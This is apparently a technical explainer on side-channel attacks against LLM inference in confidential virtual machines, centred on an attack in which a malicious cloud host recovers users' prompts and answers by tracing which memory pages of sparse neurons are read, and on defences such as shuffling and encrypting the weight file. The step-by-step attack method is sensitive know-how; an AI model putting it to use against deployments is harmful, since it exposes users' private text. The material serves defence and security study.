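# Defences against memory-access side channels in LLM inference: randomised weight layout, encryption at rest and oblivious RAM

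## Model weights, memory pages and what a host can see

A memory-access side channel leaks information through which memory locations a program accesses and in what order. Encrypting the memory does not prevent this, because encryption hides the contents of each location but not the pattern of accesses. A large language model (LLM) leaks in this way whenever the server running it reads different parts of the model for different text. Someone who can observe these reads and knows where each part of the model is stored may be able to infer what the user typed.

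Defences come in four kinds. An operator can hide where the parts of the model are stored by shuffling the model file in a secret order and encrypting it on disk. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic method that adds extra reads and keeps moving the data, hides which parts the program needs. A program can also read the same parts for every input, though this means doing work it could have skipped. Finally, the platform can try to prevent memory accesses from being observed. Judging these defences requires knowing how an LLM uses its weights and what the owner of a rented machine can observe.

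### From text to reads of memory

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Gemma-7b has 256,000. A tokeniser splits the user's prompt into tokens. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides inference, the running of a trained model, into two stages. In prefill, the server runs the model on the whole prompt to get the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, then draws the first token of the answer from that distribution. In decode, it appends the new token to the sequence, runs the model again and draws another, repeating until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes through the model.

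The weights are the numbers that the model acquired in training. They sit in a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7b), and each layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately, and it is the part that matters most here. It takes a vector $x$ of length $d_{\text{model}}$, stretches it to a greater length $d_{\text{ff}}$ (the up projection), applies an activation function $\sigma$ to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length (the down projection):

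$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{ff}}} h_i\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th column of the matrix $W_{\text{down}}$. Many recent models compute $h$ with an extra gating matrix, but the sum on the right stays the same. Each index $i$ stands for one neuron, meaning a hidden unit and its column of down-projection weights. Llama-2-7b has 11,008 neurons per layer.

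If $h_i$ is zero, column $w_i$ adds nothing to the output, so a program can skip reading it. Zeros are common in models that use the activation function ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In the ReLU models that Jo and colleagues profiled, a neuron was active for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens on average, depending on the model. Engineers call this activation sparsity. In models with other activation functions, they have to create it, either by swapping in ReLU and training further or by dropping the smallest values at run time. Jo and colleagues cite a 32% cut in computation for OPT-6.7b, a ReLU model. Skipping columns also causes the leak, because the set of columns that the program reads then depends on the token.

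### From the disk to memory

An operating system allocates and tracks memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. In Llama-2-7b, one neuron's column holds 4,096 weights of two bytes each, or 8 KiB. If the file stores a column's weights side by side, at least one whole page holds only that neuron's weights, wherever the column begins. An observer who sees an access to that page can therefore infer that the neuron fired. The weight layout is this mapping between parts of the model and their locations in the file and in memory.

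Programs that run LLMs often map the file of model weights into their address space without reading any of it at first. In *Beyond System Calls*, Kim, Lee and Bahn describe how the weights are then loaded. When the program first touches a mapped address, the processor finds no memory behind it and raises a page fault. The operating system's kernel then fetches the missing page of the file from storage, puts it in the page cache (the memory where the kernel keeps copies of file data) and lets the program continue. Later accesses to the same page go straight to memory without involving the kernel.

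Kim and colleagues traced these faults on a Samsung Galaxy S22 phone running four AI applications. They found long sequential scans of the weight files, over ranges from about 570 MB for a chat application to 3.9 GB for audio transcription. The traces capture only loading, because reading a page already in memory causes no fault, so they are not evidence of how the weights are accessed afterwards, token by token. Results from a phone also may not apply to servers, though the fault mechanism they describe is standard in the Linux kernel.

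On a cloud server, the program normally runs inside a virtual machine, where its memory addresses are translated twice. The program uses guest-virtual addresses. The operating system inside the virtual machine, called the guest, keeps page tables that translate these into guest-physical addresses. The guest treats guest-physical addresses as real memory, but a second set of tables translates them into host-physical addresses, which refer to actual memory chips. In an ordinary virtual machine, this second set is maintained by the host, which is the machine owner's software (the hypervisor and its tools). The host can therefore take away the memory behind any guest page, and the processor will notify the host when the guest next accesses that page.

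### What a confidential virtual machine protects

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is meant for customers who do not want to trust the host. The processor encrypts the CVM's memory and isolates it from all other software on the machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX); AMD and Arm have their own. In the TDX base specification, Intel (2025) promises to keep the contents of the guest's memory and the state of its processor confidential from the hypervisor, among others. The guest's private memory has its own key, which the host never holds. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues), a host that tries to read private memory gets a fixed pattern back, so it cannot even compare ciphertexts over time.

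TDX also removes the host's direct control over the second set of page tables, at least for private memory. These tables are encrypted under the guest's own key, and only the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs between the host and guest, can edit them. The host must request changes through the module.

According to Intel's white paper on TDX, the hypervisor "continues to be the resource manager", deciding when the guest runs, adding and removing pages, and changing page sizes. The Linux kernel documentation on confidential computing likewise describes the host as managing a guest's life cycle and its access to the machine's resources. The host keeps this control because a cloud provider must divide one machine among many customers, and it could hardly do so if a guest could refuse to give back memory.

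The host also serves the guest's disk. Slides by Intel (2024) show that in TDX 1.0 and 1.5, devices cannot access private memory, so data pass through a buffer shared by guest and host, often called a bounce buffer. For every read, the guest specifies the disk sectors to read and the buffer's address. The host copies the sectors into the buffer, and the guest then copies them into private memory, typically into its page cache. Intel's specification leaves it to the guest's own software to protect such data cryptographically, which disk encryption such as dm-crypt does.

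Jo and colleagues identify three things a host can observe under this division of labour. The first is the list of disk sectors requested. A host that knows how the disk is organised can convert a sector number into a position in the model file. The second is page allocations. When the guest touches a page that has no memory behind it yet, the guest stops and the host supplies a page, so the host learns when and in what order these events happen. The third is page accesses. The host can block pages that are already in use and wait for the guest to touch them. The ordered record of touches, without any contents, is a page-access trace.

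A CVM can give the host a page-access trace while working exactly as specified. Hornetz and colleagues point out that Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels through shared hardware and leaves developers to deal with them. In its security review of TDX 1.5, Google acknowledged the risk of attacks that leak memory access patterns but also put them out of scope.

### The page-fault channel

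Learning secrets from page faults predates CVMs. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) studied two systems that shield an application from the operating system beneath it, Haven and InkTag. Haven was designed for Intel SGX, an earlier technology that protects a region, called an enclave, inside a single process. InkTag relied on a trusted hypervisor.

In a small example from their paper, a program counts logins by adding one to either of two counters, depending on the user's sex. If the counters are on different pages, the operating system can withdraw access to both and let the program run. The page that causes the fault reveals the user's sex, although the operating system has read nothing from either page.

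A page fault reveals only the page that was accessed, not the exact address, and many functions and variables may share a page. Xu and colleagues therefore also looked at the pages touched just before. A sequence of two or three faults was usually enough to identify a single access. They extracted whole text documents from a font renderer and a spell checker, and the outlines of images from a JPEG library, each from a single run of the program. Cache attacks of that period typically needed many runs to average out noise, but this channel has no noise because the attacker causes the faults being measured.

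The attack had two constraints, and both also apply to LLMs. First, the attacker had to know what each page held. Xu and colleagues assumed that the program files were public and analysed them by hand beforehand. Second, page faults are so slow that a naive attack can increase the running time by several orders of magnitude, so a careful attacker watches few pages.

Several defences in the following years hid page faults from the operating system, but *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults* (Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could track which pages a program used without any faults. When a processor looks up an address, it sets an "accessed" bit in the page table, and it sets a "dirty" bit on the first write to the page. SGX left the page tables in the operating system's memory, where an attacker could read those bits. The attacker could also test whether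 parts of the page table had recently entered the processor's cache. Van Bulck and colleagues used these methods to recover signing keys from the cryptographic library Libgcrypt without causing a page fault.

TDX removes that opening, since the host cannot read the second-stage tables for private memory, but a variant of the older method still works. Hornetz and colleagues describe how the host can ask the TDX module to block a range of guest-physical addresses, a function that exists for ordinary memory management and for moving guests between machines. When the guest next accesses the range, it stops, and the host receives a report of which page it was. The host then unblocks that page and lets the guest continue. Repeating this yields the page-access trace. The researchers also take timing measurements on the processor's caches, which refine the trace from 4 KiB pages to 64-byte cache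 lines.

### Which reads depend on the text

Ordinary inference reveals little to a host that watches which memory pages are read. A dense feed-forward layer multiplies by every column of $W_{\text{down}}$, even those whose activations are zero, and the up projection and attention also use all their weights. The program reads these weights in a fixed order for every token, so two prompts of equal length with answers of equal length produce the same trace over them. The host can estimate the answer's length by counting passes, but the choice of words does not affect which weight pages the program reads.

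This breaks down in four places.

Sparse feed-forward layers leak information through their memory accesses because the program skips the columns of inactive neurons. Jo and colleagues based their attack on this leak.

Accesses to the embedding table also depend on the input, even in a dense model. The table holds one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and the model starts processing a token by fetching that token's row. In Llama-2-7b, at two bytes per weight, a row fills 8 KiB, as a neuron's column does, so a page number could identify the token directly. Jo and colleagues report an attack by Gao and colleagues that recovers both prompts and answers by observing these lookups through the processor's cache.

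A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Only the chosen experts' weights are read. An expert is far larger than a page, so a host that sees which pages are accessed can tell which experts ran. A single routing decision narrows down the token much less than a pattern over thousands of neurons does, but the host can observe one in every mixture-of-experts layer.

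The tokeniser runs before the model uses any weights. It looks up fragments of the user's text in a hash map, a table in which the position of an entry depends on the entry itself. Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts from a single trace of these lookups. The recovered prompts were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Tokenisation usually runs on the main processor even when a graphics processor runs the model, so moving the model to other hardware does not help.

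A defence for one of these places does not protect the others. Jo and colleagues, for instance, assume that the operator has already protected the embedding table. Shuffling the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ would not move the tokeniser's hash map.

### The attackers

Attackers differ in their access to the machine and in what they know. The main one is a malicious host, because a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is supposed to keep the host out. The second is a co-located process, an unprivileged program on the same machine. The third has physical access and taps the bus, the wiring between the processor and memory chips. Memory encryption protects data on the bus, but Jo and colleagues note that the addresses can still expose which weights the processor fetches.

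| Attacker | What it can observe | Published case, and what the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious host | Page accesses, page allocations and disk sectors requested; cache lines through timing | Jo and colleagues: a copy of the weights, no queries. Hornetz and colleagues: queries, no weights |
| Co-located process | Cache lines that it shares with the victim, through timing; no faults and no disk requests | Gao and colleagues: a copy of the weights, no queries |
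| Physical access to the memory bus | Addresses of reads that the processor's caches do not absorb | Hua and colleagues, for stealing a model; no case of recovering text in the comparison by Jo and colleagues |

The threat models for both TDX attacks in the table exclude physical access. Intel's white paper lists an insider with access to the memory bus as an adversary, but claims only a limited defence against that attacker.

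Any of the three may have a copy of the weights. They can often download one, because many private services run a public model, perhaps with private fine-tuning. An attacker who has the weights can compute which neurons each token activates and compare the results with the trace.

An attacker with query access can send their own prompts to the victim's service. This permits profiling, in which the attacker submits known text, watches which memory pages are accessed, and maps those pages to meanings without seeing the weights. Jo and colleagues observe that every published attack they compare needs either the weights or query access. They add that their own attack could use queries instead of the weights.

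In their setting, the host cannot submit prompts, because each user has a dedicated CVM and reaches it over an authenticated, encrypted channel. This assumption is reasonable for a company running a private assistant, but it fits a public chat service poorly, because whoever controls the host can open an account like anyone else. If the service runs a public model, they will also have the weights.

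## How page accesses to weights reveal a user's text

The four defences have to counter SparSEEty, an attack that Jo and colleagues published as a preprint in August 2026. The attacker controls the host and records only which of about a hundred memory pages, chosen in advance, the program touches while it works on each token. From that record they can reconstruct the prompt and the answer almost word for word, without seeing either text or any number that the model computes.

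The attack has three steps. The attacker must find out which pages hold which neurons, observe which of those neurons' weights the program reads for each token, and work out which token would have caused those reads. Blocking any one step stops the attack, unless the attacker can complete that step another way.

### Tying pages to neurons

The attacker has a copy of the model file, so they know where each neuron's weights are in it. While the CVM loads the model, the attacker matches the disk sectors the guest requests with the memory pages it then starts using. This gave Jo and colleagues the guest-physical address of each neuron they wanted to watch. The weights don't move after loading, so the attacker needs to do this only once.

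Jo and colleagues assumed that the guest already had two common protections, address space layout randomisation and disk integrity checking, but neither prevents this attack. Layout randomisation puts a program's code and data at unpredictable virtual addresses, but the host traces the weights to their guest-physical pages and never needs the virtual addresses. Integrity checking, with a tool such as dm-verity, stops the host from altering the weights but does not hide which weights the guest requests.

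Shuffling the neurons into a secret order within the file and encrypting the file would prevent the host from identifying which neuron was loaded, though the host could still detect a disk read followed by a page filling up.

### How much one page reveals

An attacker who knows where the weights are can link page accesses to individual neurons if each neuron has at least one page to itself. This is true of Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b at the usual precision of 16 bits per weight. A Llama-2-7b neuron takes 8 KiB, or two pages' worth, so at least one page holds only its weights. A Gemma-7b neuron has 3,072 weights and fills a page and a half, so two neighbouring neurons take up three pages and share only the middle one.

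Many operators compress weights to 4 bits to save memory. A Llama-2-7b neuron would then take 2 KiB, so two neurons would fit on a page, and an access would show only that at least one of them was active. (Real 4-bit formats also store scaling factors, so a neuron takes slightly more than 2 KiB and some neurons straddle two pages.) Jo and colleagues tested only 16-bit weights, but simple arithmetic suggests how much this would blur the attacker's view. If each neuron is active with probability $p$, independently of its neighbour, the program touches a page holding two neurons with probability

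$$1-(1-p)^2$$

Compressing weights to 4 bits is unlikely to be much of a defence, even though it puts two neurons on each page. The program accesses a page if either neuron is active. If each is active independently with probability $p = 50\%$, this happens 75% of the time, and each observation gives the attacker 0.81 bits of information instead of 1, where one bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. For rarely active neurons, sharing a page increases the information per observation. At $p = 1.48\%$, the average in the sparsest model that Jo and colleagues profiled, it rises from 0.11 to 0.19 bits because accesses are less rare. A layer of Llama-2-7b would still have about 5,500 pages, and the attacker needs around a hundred.

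*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this. Its attack on a sparse model used a different route, which revealed only whether at least one of four neighbouring activations was non-zero. This was still enough to infer the latitude and longitude of a place named in the prompt about as well as from the full internal state of the original, non-sparse model.

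### Observing the reads

Once the attacker knows which pages hold the weights of the neurons to watch, the host blocks those pages, so the guest stops each time it accesses one. For each token, this produces one bit per watched neuron, which is 1 if the program read the neuron's weights and 0 if it did not. The bits do not show how strongly a neuron was active.

The attacker must also work out which token each read belongs to. This is fairly easy for the answer, because the model generates it one token at a time. During prefill, however, the server runs the whole prompt through one layer before starting the next. Jo and colleagues could still separate the tokens because the software they attacked processes them one after another within the down projection.

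A program could read each neuron's weights once for all the prompt tokens that need them. The host would then learn only that at least one token in the prompt had activated the neuron. If tokens were independent, a neuron active on 25.65% of tokens (the highest average for any ReLU-type model in the study) would be activated at least once in 99.7% of 20-token prompts. The prompt would be much harder to recover, but the answer would leak as before, and answers often repeat much of the question.

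Every stop takes time, and a large slowdown might alert the customer. Jo and colleagues therefore watched only the first layer, where a neuron's activity depends most directly on the current token; later layers mix in more of the surrounding text. They used about 135,000 tokens of Wikipedia to choose the neurons, starting with the one whose activity was hardest to predict and repeatedly adding the one that contributed the most new information. This choice matters greatly for some models. With 100 neurons picked at random, the attack on OPT-6.7b recovered almost nothing.

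Several defences break this link. If the program read every neuron's weights for every token, each string would be all ones. With oblivious RAM, the host would still see the reads but could not tell which neurons they were for. If the platform hid page accesses from the host, the host could not record a string at all.

### Finding the token

The attacker now needs to find the token that would produce the observed string. With a copy of the weights, they can run the model themselves and compute the string for any candidate. Let $b_i$ be the string observed at position $i$, and let $b(v)$ be the string that token $v$ would produce if it came after the text recovered so far. The attacker then picks

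$$\hat{x}_i = \underset{v\,:\,b(v)=b_i}{\arg\max}\; P(v \mid \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{i-1})$$

This is the token the model considers most likely to come next among those that match the observation. The search goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least likely token and stops at the first match, usually after a few candidates. It can be run later and on another machine.

Using the model's own predictions helps when several tokens produce the same string, but it also explains the errors. In one example, Jo and colleagues watched 40 neurons of OPT-6.7b, and the attack recovered the date "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". In another, with 30 neurons of ReluLLaMA-7B, it recovered "November" as "September". Both wrong tokens fitted the context and matched the true ones on every watched neuron. The attack still correctly recovered the text that followed. Jo and colleagues attribute this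 to their use of the first layer, where the current token matters more than the ones before it.

Keeping the weights secret would stop the attacker from computing $b(v)$, but Jo and colleagues doubt that this protection would last long. If the service runs a public model, an attacker may be able to identify it from its behaviour and download a copy. When the model was privately fine-tuned with a small adapter, Jo and colleagues had to watch more neurons, but the attack still worked. An attacker who can query the model could also use profiling instead of the weights.

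### How many neurons the attacker needs

Observing whether each of 15 neurons is active would be enough to tell 32,000 tokens apart, because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$, if each neuron were active for exactly half of all tokens and independently of the other 14. Real neurons meet neither condition. In OPT-6.7b, the sparsest model in the study, the average neuron is active for 1.48% of tokens, so the answer is nearly always "no" and provides only 0.11 bits on average. Even if such neurons were independent, it would take about 140 of them to distinguish the model's 50,272 tokens. Neurons also tend to be active together, and when they do, observing the second adds little information to the first.

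The attacker can make up part of the difference by choosing informative neurons and using the model's predictions, which rule out most of the vocabulary at most positions. The table compares the number of neurons Jo and colleagues had to watch in each model for nearly complete recovery with the ideal minimum for that model's vocabulary.

| Model | Activation function | Neurons per layer | Size of one neuron | Vocabulary | Ideal minimum | Neurons watched for near-complete recovery |
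|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | ReLU | 16,384 | 8 KiB | 50,272 | 16 | 80 or more |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | ReLU, added after training | 11,008 | 8 KiB | 32,000 | 15 | about 30 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | Squared ReLU | 16,384 | 8 KiB | 256,000 | 18 | about 30 |
| Llama-2-7b | SwiGLU, smallest half of activations dropped | 11,008 | 8 KiB | 32,000 | 15 | about 30 |
| Gemma-7b | GeGLU, smallest half of activations dropped | 24,576 | 6 KiB | 256,000 | 18 | about 30 |

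Making the vocabulary eight times larger had little effect on the attack, as expected, since identifying a token then takes only three more bits of information. Sparsity mattered more. Text was hardest to recover from the sparsest model, but the attacker could still recover it by watching more pages.

### The experiment and its results

Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a program for running sparse models, inside an Intel TDX CVM with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. PowerInfer works on individual neurons instead of whole matrices, which lets it skip the inactive ones (*PowerInfer*, 2023). The researchers normally drew 100 prompts from each of five datasets: airline reviews, medical texts, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and two synthetic collections of private prompts and system prompts.

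The measure of accuracy was BLEU, a score first devised for machine translation. It compares two texts by counting how many short runs of tokens they share, and ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). When 100 first-layer neurons were watched, the score was above 0.95 for all five models on all five datasets. Those neurons are at most 0.028% of each model's feed-forward neurons.

BLEU counts every token equally, so a text can score well even if the one name or date that matters is wrong. The errors described above were of this kind, but they came from runs with 30 or 40 neurons. With 100 neurons, most scores were close to 1, which leaves little room for such mistakes.

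Watching between 15 and 100 neurons slowed the server by 3.7% to 7.2%, depending on the model. Watching the whole first layer slowed it by 33% to 114%, mostly because the guest stopped more often. For Llama-2-7b, the guest stopped about 42 times per token with 15 neurons watched and 5,539 times with all 11,008 of the layer's neurons watched. The second figure is about half the number of neurons, as expected when the program drops half of the activations.

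A customer would probably struggle to notice a 4% slowdown on a cloud machine whose speed varies anyway, but Jo and colleagues did not test this. They measured the slowdown on a server where each virtual processor had a fixed physical core, and they did not try any method of detecting the attack. A guest that checked for unusual stops as well as lost time might be more likely to detect it.

### Where the attack applies

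The attack works only if the server skips inactive neurons and does so on the CPU, which excludes much ordinary LLM inference. Of the five models, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b leaked only because the researchers had modified PowerInfer to drop the smallest half of their activations. Others have proposed this technique to save time, so the test is fair, but it does not show that people who run Llama-2-7b in the usual way are exposed.

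PowerInfer was designed to split a model between the GPU and the CPU, but Jo and colleagues ran everything on the CPU. When they simulated an attacker who could see only the less active half of the neurons, the attack still worked on most models but failed almost completely on OPT-6.7b.

The attacker also needs the weights of the base model, but not query access. Jo and colleagues tested the attack only where each CVM serves one user. A public service may process several users' tokens together, and the attacker would then have to work out whose token caused each read.

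The experiments covered only Intel's technology. According to *SNPeek* (2025), AMD and Arm, like Intel, exclude page-table leaks from the threat models of their confidential virtual machines. A similar attack may therefore work on their processors, although the host would have to work out again for each how to match pages to neurons.

So far the evidence comes from one preprint, on models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers' laboratory at Yonsei University listed no journal or conference for it in August 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a reply by early October. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so each neuron would fill more pages and be no harder to single out. It is not known whether a hundred neurons would still be enough.

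The closest independent evidence is the attack by Yan and colleagues, who also targeted PowerInfer but in an AMD CVM. They observed the encrypted memory where the program stores its activations after ReLU, rather than reads of the weights. AMD's processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same contents at the same physical address always give the same ciphertext. The host can have the processor move pages to a single address, learn the ciphertext of a block of zeros there, and so find out which activations are zero.

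Yan and colleagues used this on a 13-billion-parameter model that had been asked for the coordinates of a place. They trained simple linear predictors on most of a set of 39,585 place names and tested them on the rest. Their results show, with a different method and different hardware, that the pattern of active neurons reveals something about what the user wrote. They do not confirm the accuracy that Jo and colleagues report, because inferring a location from a prompt of known form is much easier than recovering arbitrary text.

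Reading every weight for every token would not hide ReLU's zeros from a host that can read ciphertexts, because ReLU produces the same zeros whether or not the program skips the corresponding weights. Shuffling the weights in the model file would not necessarily change the order of the activations in working memory either. Intel TDX blocks their attack by denying the host access to the ciphertexts. AMD offers a similar protection, but only on newer processors with suitable memory, and the customer must require it when starting the CVM. When Yan and colleagues wrote their paper, hosts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still read the ciphertexts of AMD-based CVMs.

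## Encrypting the model file and shuffling its weights

To keep the host from learning which page holds which neuron, Jo and colleagues suggest shuffling the down-projection weights within the model file, then encrypting the file, or the whole disk, with a key the host does not hold. The host would still record a string of ones and zeros for each token but could not tell which neurons the digits stood for.

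The main argument for this defence is its low overhead. The operator shuffles the model once, before deployment. The server then runs the same code and reads as many columns per token as before, so it keeps the full benefit of skipping inactive neurons. Jo and colleagues cite work in which this sparsity made inference up to twice as fast, a gain the operator would lose by turning sparsity off. The model is decrypted only when the guest loads it from disk. Oblivious RAM, by contrast, adds work to every read. The defence also needs no new processor and no help from the cloud provider. These advantages are inferred from the design, however, as Jo and colleagues describe the defence in only a few sentences and report no test of it.

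### Why encryption alone leaves the layout visible

Operators of CVMs often encrypt their disks anyway, so it would be convenient if that were a sufficient defence. On Linux they usually use dm-crypt, a part of the kernel that sits between the file system and the disk. It encrypts data when it is written and decrypts it when it is read, so the encrypted disk appears to the guest as an ordinary one.

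dm-crypt encrypts the disk sector by sector, in units of 512 bytes by default. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-crypt* page, a parameter called the offset sets the sector of the real disk where the encrypted data begin. Sector 0 of the guest's disk goes there, sector 1 goes next to it, and so on. The operator can enlarge the unit to up to 4,096 bytes, but the order stays the same. According to the *dm-crypt* guide from cryptsetup, the tool that sets up these disks, common modes use the sector's number in the encryption. Two sectors with the same contents therefore look different on the real disk, but each is still where the host would expect it.

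Designers keep the sectors in order for speed. Thompson (2017) writes in *Demystifying Full-Disk Encryption* that decrypting a sector should require no disk activity beyond reading the corresponding encrypted sector. A format that scattered the sectors would need a map to find them, and it would break long reads into many short ones.

Suppose that an operator stores Llama-2-7b unshuffled on such a disk, with each neuron's column in one piece. A column is 8 KiB, or 16 sectors. Let $b$ be the byte position in the public file where the first layer's columns begin, $f$ the sector of the guest's disk where the file begins, and $c$ the dm-crypt offset. If the file lies in one unbroken stretch, neuron $i$ (counting from zero) begins at real sector

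$$s_i = c + f + \frac{b + 8192\,i}{512} = c + f + \frac{b}{512} + 16\,i$$

Suppose $c = 32{,}768$, $f = 1{,}000{,}000$, and $b$ is 1 GiB, or 2,097,152 sectors. To load neuron 5,000, the guest must request sectors 3,209,920 to 3,209,935. A host that knows the three constants can subtract them from the first sector number and divide by 16 to get 5,000. Encryption stops the host from reading the 8 KiB it delivers, but it already has the same 8 KiB in its own copy of the model.

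The host knows $b$ from the public file. It can usually also work out $c$, because LUKS2, the common format for these disks, puts a readable header before the encrypted data. The host then only has to find $f$.

### What full-disk encryption does hide

In the published attack, Jo and colleagues found $f$ by reading the partition table of the guest's disk, locating the right partition and looking up the model file's inode, the file system's record of where a file's blocks are. Encrypting only the model file would leave the partition table and inode readable. Encrypting the whole disk makes the inode unreadable, so the host has to find $f$ another way.

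The host can probably find $f$ by watching the model load. This is an inference, because Jo and colleagues say that dm-crypt alone is insufficient but do not report attacking an encrypted disk. At two bytes per weight, Llama-2-7b takes up about 13 GB, and few other files on a server's disk are likely to be that long. If the server reads its weights in a long sequential scan, like the phone applications that Kim and colleagues traced, the host will see a run of requests about as long as the public file and can get $f$ from the run's first sector. The host could learn more if dm-crypt is set to pass through "discards", which are optional notices from the file system to the disk that certain blocks are free. The Linux kernel documentation warns that this setting may reveal the type of file system and the space in use.

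The host could have difficulty if the file system has split the file into several pieces, each with its own starting sector, or if the program reads the weights in a different order from the file. Even so, the operator would be relying on a very small secret. A 1 TB disk has about two billion sectors, so $f$ is at most 31 bits. The host could also check its guesses offline, since a wrong starting point should turn the recovered text into nonsense.

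Disk encryption protects the weights only while they are on the host's disk. After the guest decrypts them, the processor's memory encryption protects them. dm-crypt's ordinary modes do not replace dm-verity, because they give the guest no way to detect weights that the host has altered. According to the kernel documentation, dm-crypt also has authenticated modes, but these need extra space for every sector, which a companion component, dm-integrity, must provide.

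### Reordering the neurons

The shuffle has to change where each neuron's weights are without changing what the model computes. This is possible because the order of neurons within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by $P$ rearranges its entries, and multiplying by the transpose $P^{\mathsf T}$ puts them back, so $P^{\mathsf T}P$ is the identity. The activation function $\sigma$ treats every entry separately and in the same way, so it makes no difference whether the program rearranges the entries before or after applying it: $\sigma(Pz) = P\,\sigma(z)$. If the operator reorders the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the same way, the layer computes

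$$W_{\text{down}}P^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma(P\,W_{\text{up}}\,x) = W_{\text{down}}P^{\mathsf T}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

which is what it computed before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same result as a sum with its terms in a different order. It also covers layers that add a constant, or bias, to each neuron, in which case the biases have to move with their neurons.

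As an example, take a layer with three neurons, ReLU as its activation function and the input $x = (2, 1)$. The rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ are $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the neurons get the values 3, 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 3, 1 and 0. The columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(5, 5)$. The output is

$$3\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(0,2) = (3,2)$$

and the program never reads the third column.

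Now the operator moves the third neuron to the front. The values after ReLU become 0, 3 and 1, the columns become $(5, 5)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the output is still $(3, 2)$. The program skips the first column in storage and reads the other two. A host that assumed the public order would conclude that neurons 2 and 3 had fired, when it was 1 and 2. The operator must move the rows along with the columns, because moving the columns alone would change the output to $(16, 15)$.

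The gated layers of models such as Llama-2-7b multiply two sets of values entry by entry:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that the output again stays the same if the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ are all reordered by the same permutation. This holds because $(Pa)\odot(Pb) = P(a\odot b)$. It still holds if the smallest half of the activations is dropped, since reordering the activations does not change which are smallest, apart from ties. The method therefore covers all five models that Jo and colleagues attacked.

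On a real computer, shuffling may change the last digits of the outputs, because adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The operator also has to reorder anything else that the software stores per neuron. PowerInfer, for instance, can use a small model to predict which neurons will be active, and that model's outputs would have to follow the new order. Jo and colleagues had switched this feature off.

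The neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7b can be arranged in 11,008! orders. Guessing the right one would take about 132,000 bits of information, compared with the 31 bits or fewer that hide where an unshuffled file starts. But the shuffle happens within each layer, so a host that has found the start of the file still knows which stretch of it contains the first layer's down projection. The host can probably also still tell where one token ends and the next begins. Jo and colleagues used pages of program code and of the up projection as markers for that, and any page of the up projection would work. Unlike *CloakLM* (2026), which remaps GPU pages dynamically, the shuffle keeps the same order from one request to the next, so an attacker with query access can try to relearn it by profiling.

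### Shuffling only the storage

An operator could instead leave the model's neurons in their original order and scatter only the stored columns, using a lookup table to find each neuron's column. This seems simpler because the rest of the model is unchanged, but a sparse program would read the table only for active neurons, and the host can watch those reads too.

With four bytes per entry, the table for one layer of Llama-2-7b takes up 11 pages, and each full page covers 1,024 neurons. If the program looks up each neuron just before reading its column, the host sees an access to a page of the table followed by an access to a page of weights. The host can then infer that the column belongs to one of at most 1,024 neurons, out of 11,008 in the layer. Timing measurements like those of Hornetz and colleagues would reduce this to 16 neurons, the number of entries in one cache line.

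Accesses to the table alone could reveal the text. If the neurons of OPT-6.7b were independent and all as active as the average one, the program would touch a given cache line of the table for about 21% of tokens, so whether it touched that line would give the host information about the token. The host would learn from the table much of what the operator had tried to hide by scattering the columns.

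Scanning the whole table every time would close this gap with little overhead, since the table is only 43 KiB, compared with 86 MiB for the layer's columns. Reordering the neurons throughout the layer avoids the problem, because the up projection then produces the activations in the new order and the program doesn't need to look anything up.

### Why the file needs both measures

| | Host can read the file | File encrypted at rest |
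|---|---|---|
| **Original order** | The host finds each neuron from the file system and its own copy of the model | The host subtracts constants from the sector number and gets the same answer |
| **Shuffled order** | The host compares each column with the public weights and recovers the order | The host sees which pages the program reads but not which neurons they hold |

Shuffling without encryption fails almost at once if the model is public. Every column of the shuffled file is an exact copy of a column in the public file, so the host can work out the shuffle by matching identical columns.

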